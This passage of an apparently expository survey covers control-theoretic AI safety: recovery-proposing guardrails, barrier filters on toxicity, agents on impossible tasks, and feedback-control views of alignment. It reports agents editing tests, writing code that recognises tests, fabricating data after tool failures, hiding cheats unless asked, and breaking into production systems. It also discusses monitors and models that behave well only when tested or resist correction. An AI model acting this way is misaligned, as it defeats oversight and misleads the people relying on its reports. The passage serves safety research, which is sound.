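Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues object that doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when a car is approaching an obstacle. They train a guardrail that detects danger and proposes an action to avoid it. It works like the reachability filter described earlier but uses a text description instead of measured coordinates. It replaces any action from which it predicts the agent could not recover.

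Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail, a language model with about a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in simulation. In their driving task, a car has to pass between obstacles. The agent reads the car's position and surroundings as text and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. They first let each candidate steer at every step.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
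|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail given only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The guardrail's success rate was only about eight percentage points lower when it read text instead of coordinates. But most of its remaining errors were dangerous. It classified as safe 44 percent of the actions from which its own recovery policy would have failed. The two general-purpose models had no training for the task, and newer models have since overtaken them, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

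Pandya and colleagues also compared their guardrail with a monitor that had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. When the monitor raised an alarm, the run stopped. This method had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation let a moving car stop instantly, and no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. Giving the monitor a good recovery policy helped little, because the car was often beyond recovery by the time the monitor raised an alarm.

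Their shopping task shows the same thing. An agent may remove up to five items from a cart to bring its total below $50 at checkout. In one case the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected eight-billion-parameter model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal reduced the total, but with two removals left, the cheapest cart the model could still reach cost $50.99, so it could no longer succeed. It finished at $118.98. With the guardrail, the agent kept the $23.95 item and finished at $40.94.

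The guardrail met the budget for seven of the eight starting carts, while the unprotected models met it for four or five. GPT-4o also met it for seven without special training, so a guardrail may add little where a capable model can already do the task, but eight cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver, who ignored any warning that did not sound urgent. Its advice raised the share of successful trips from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, but 57.1 percent still failed. The guardrail is a weak actuator in this setup because the driver can ignore it, and better prediction would not give it more control.

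None of these results comes with a proof. The training also needs a simulator that reliably predicts the consequences of actions. Engineers have such simulators for cars, but much office work has none.

### A barrier on the text itself

For a chatbot, the text itself may be the harm, and the failure boundary can then be a limit on a toxicity score. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, apply a barrier method to the calculation inside the model. They treat the passage through the network's layers as time, so that the vector representing each token moves along a path. Let h be the permitted toxicity minus the score that a classifier gives to the last token. An earlier barrier method kept h above zero but allowed it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues require h to stay above a margin ε, using the function

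V(h) = ln( h/(h − ε) )

V grows without limit as h approaches the margin ε. The filter makes V fall towards a chosen level whenever it is too high, so V stays finite and h never reaches ε. The filter acts by changing the first token's vector, and a quadratic programme finds the smallest change that meets the requirement.

The filter can work only if a change to the first token can push the last one in any direction. This holds if a matrix calculated from the model's attention weights has a nonzero determinant. For any single state, almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition. But the exceptional weights may differ from state to state, so a trained model could satisfy it at one state and not at another. Engineers therefore have to check each model at every state that the generation may pass through. The filter also cannot work at states where the classifier's score is flat, meaning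 that it does not change when the last token changes.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with two tokens that move on a circle. In 150 trials, none crossed the toxicity limit, and the median closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method. Two trials still entered the margin of 0.1. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because the theorem assumes continuous control, while the simulation runs in time steps. The filter also used 56 times as much control effort. The theorem sets no limit on that effort, so it leaves out a constraint like the motor limit in the running example. When an adversary disturbed the control with a strength of 0.2, 65 percent of the trials crossed the toxicity limit, compared with 78 percent for the earlier method.

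Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models, which have separate layers and generate text partly at random. Even if their approach succeeded completely, it would bound only a classifier's score. For an agent that moves money, the wording of its messages is a poor guide to the harm the agent may do.

### What agents do when a task is impossible

A filter restricts an agent's actions, but the agent's own behavior still matters wherever the filter has gaps. It matters most when no permitted action achieves the goal, much like the desperate agent's situation in active inference. Researchers study this situation by giving agents tasks they cannot complete honestly.

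*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. On tasks with many files, GPT-5 passed 76 percent when one expected value was wrong and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. On short single-function tasks with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

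Small changes in the agent's circumstances had large effects, as these results for contradictory tests show.

| Change | Model and task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction to stop and report bad tests | GPT-5, single function | 92% | 1% |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5, many files | 54% | 66% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | GPT-5, many files | 54% | 9% |
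| Option to flag the task for a human | o3, many files | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated attempts after failing | Average of all models, many files | 33% | 38% |

Like HALT, the option to flag the task ensures that the agent always has at least one acceptable action. A backup controller does the same for a safety filter. The option to flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so designers cannot assume that every agent will use it. Later researchers have kept this kind of exit. In the 17 experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), all 20,111 agents could write ABORT and explain why.

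Agents also invent results when a tool or data source fails. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI research agents an empty data file, and every model made up data and delivered a full report. When a required online service was unavailable, six of seven models replaced it with a fake. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, after 10 to 25 percent of tool failures. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply made the failure explicit, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. Much of this dishonesty therefore results from unclear failure reports, which engineers can easily fix.

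Whether agents admit to cheating depends on what they are asked. In *Truthgate* (2026), agents mentioned none of 52 cheats on impossible programming tasks unless asked for a final report. Another language model caught every cheat that arose naturally when it had either such a report or a complete record that the agent could not alter. The tasks were short and the samples small. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for forbidden actions in security tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models took banned shortcuts, and when asked afterwards they called this wrong less than half the time. The monitor may miss some forbidden actions, so the institute's counts are lower bounds.

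*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a case outside the laboratory in which agents given impossible tasks searched for workarounds and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A filter like Baheri and Wei's could block such a break-in if its predicates covered the method the agents used. It could not stop an agent from writing code that recognises the test, because the agent would use the same "write" call to submit a genuine solution.

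### Alignment as feedback control

Some researchers want to apply control theory to an agent's values as well as its actions. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, Beren Millidge considers how an AI system's alignment with human goals could survive recursive self-improvement (RSI). He compares the problem to sending a spacecraft to Mars, which engineers do by measuring deviations on the way and correcting them. Much of the debate instead assumes that developers must specify the right values exactly before self-improvement starts, which Millidge likens to relying on a perfect launch angle.

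On this view, developers need sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools for reading a model's internal workings. They also need actuators, such as further training, and a set-point that defines the aligned state. The whole loop must act faster than the model's values drift. Physical machines impose strict limits on delay, but Millidge notes that developers may be able to pause the system after each round of improvement for as long as the tests take.

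Readers of the essay replied that control theory solves the easier part of the problem. Nobody has a precise set-point for good values or a reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. Even with such a measurement, a system that keeps changing would need repeated correction, although one commenter argued that developers could then train the model to the set-point and would not need control theory. Control also depends on an accurate sensor. If the sensor in the running example reads 0.4 too low, a controller that drives the reading to zero holds the system at 0.4, and its records show no error. An AI system that behaves well only during tests would also produce records that show no error.

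Another reader thought that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. According to this reader, they fear that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only while it is weak. Feedback would then fail because the system resists the actuator. Ordinary control theory does not consider this possibility, since a system such as a rocket has no goals of its own.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) makes a broader case for formal control theory. It argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that researchers rarely examine how safeguards interact. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to social institutions, and identifying what people can measure and adjust at each layer. One worked example treats training as a control problem in which an LQG controller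 adjusts the model's weights to keep a safety score near its target.

The example shows how the parts would fit together, but it assumes that the score depends linearly on the weights. It also guarantees only the lowest expected cost, which can leave almost no stability margin, as in Doyle's counterexample. Perrier answers the objection that language models are too complex for such methods by pointing out that robust and stochastic control exist to handle uncertainty. However, robust control needs a stated bound on the uncertainty, and Du and Chan's survey found no such bound even for language models that only supervise a machine.

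### Guaranteed safe AI and harms without a boundary

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

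Baheri and Wei's filter is a small working example of the same scheme. Their table of outcome probabilities is the world model, the set of unsafe states is the specification, and the worst-case calculation is the verifier. The filter works because a file system has few relevant states and responds to commands in regular ways. A model of how a population would respond to an AI system's advice would be far larger, and no log could cover all the situations that matter. Sceptics argue that a guarantee is only as good as its model, and their argument is strongest for models of this kind.

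Writing the specification may be harder still. A deletion, a payment and a leaked file each happen at an identifiable moment, so an engineer can write a predicate for them. Many other harms have no boundary that anyone can write down, such as slightly misleading advice, a research report based on invented data, or people gradually ceasing to check an agent's work. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a less mathematical approach from safety engineering. They treat safety as keeping a whole system, including its people and organisations, within stated constraints, and they look for ways control could fail. The constraints can be written in words, so the method can cover harms that no formula describes. It also allows for accidents in which every AI component works as trained. The method produces a list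 of hazards but does not prove that the system is safe, and Barrett and colleagues leave alignment out of its scope.

A formal guarantee can use a cautious boundary when the exact one is unknown, and this works well for harms that depend on a few powerful actions. An engineer who cannot define a harmful payment can forbid all payments above $100, just as a pilot who does not know the exact stall angle can stay well below it. But some harms depend on the content of ordinary messages. A boundary cautious enough to prevent them would have to forbid most messages, making the filter almost as restrictive as one that permits only HALT.
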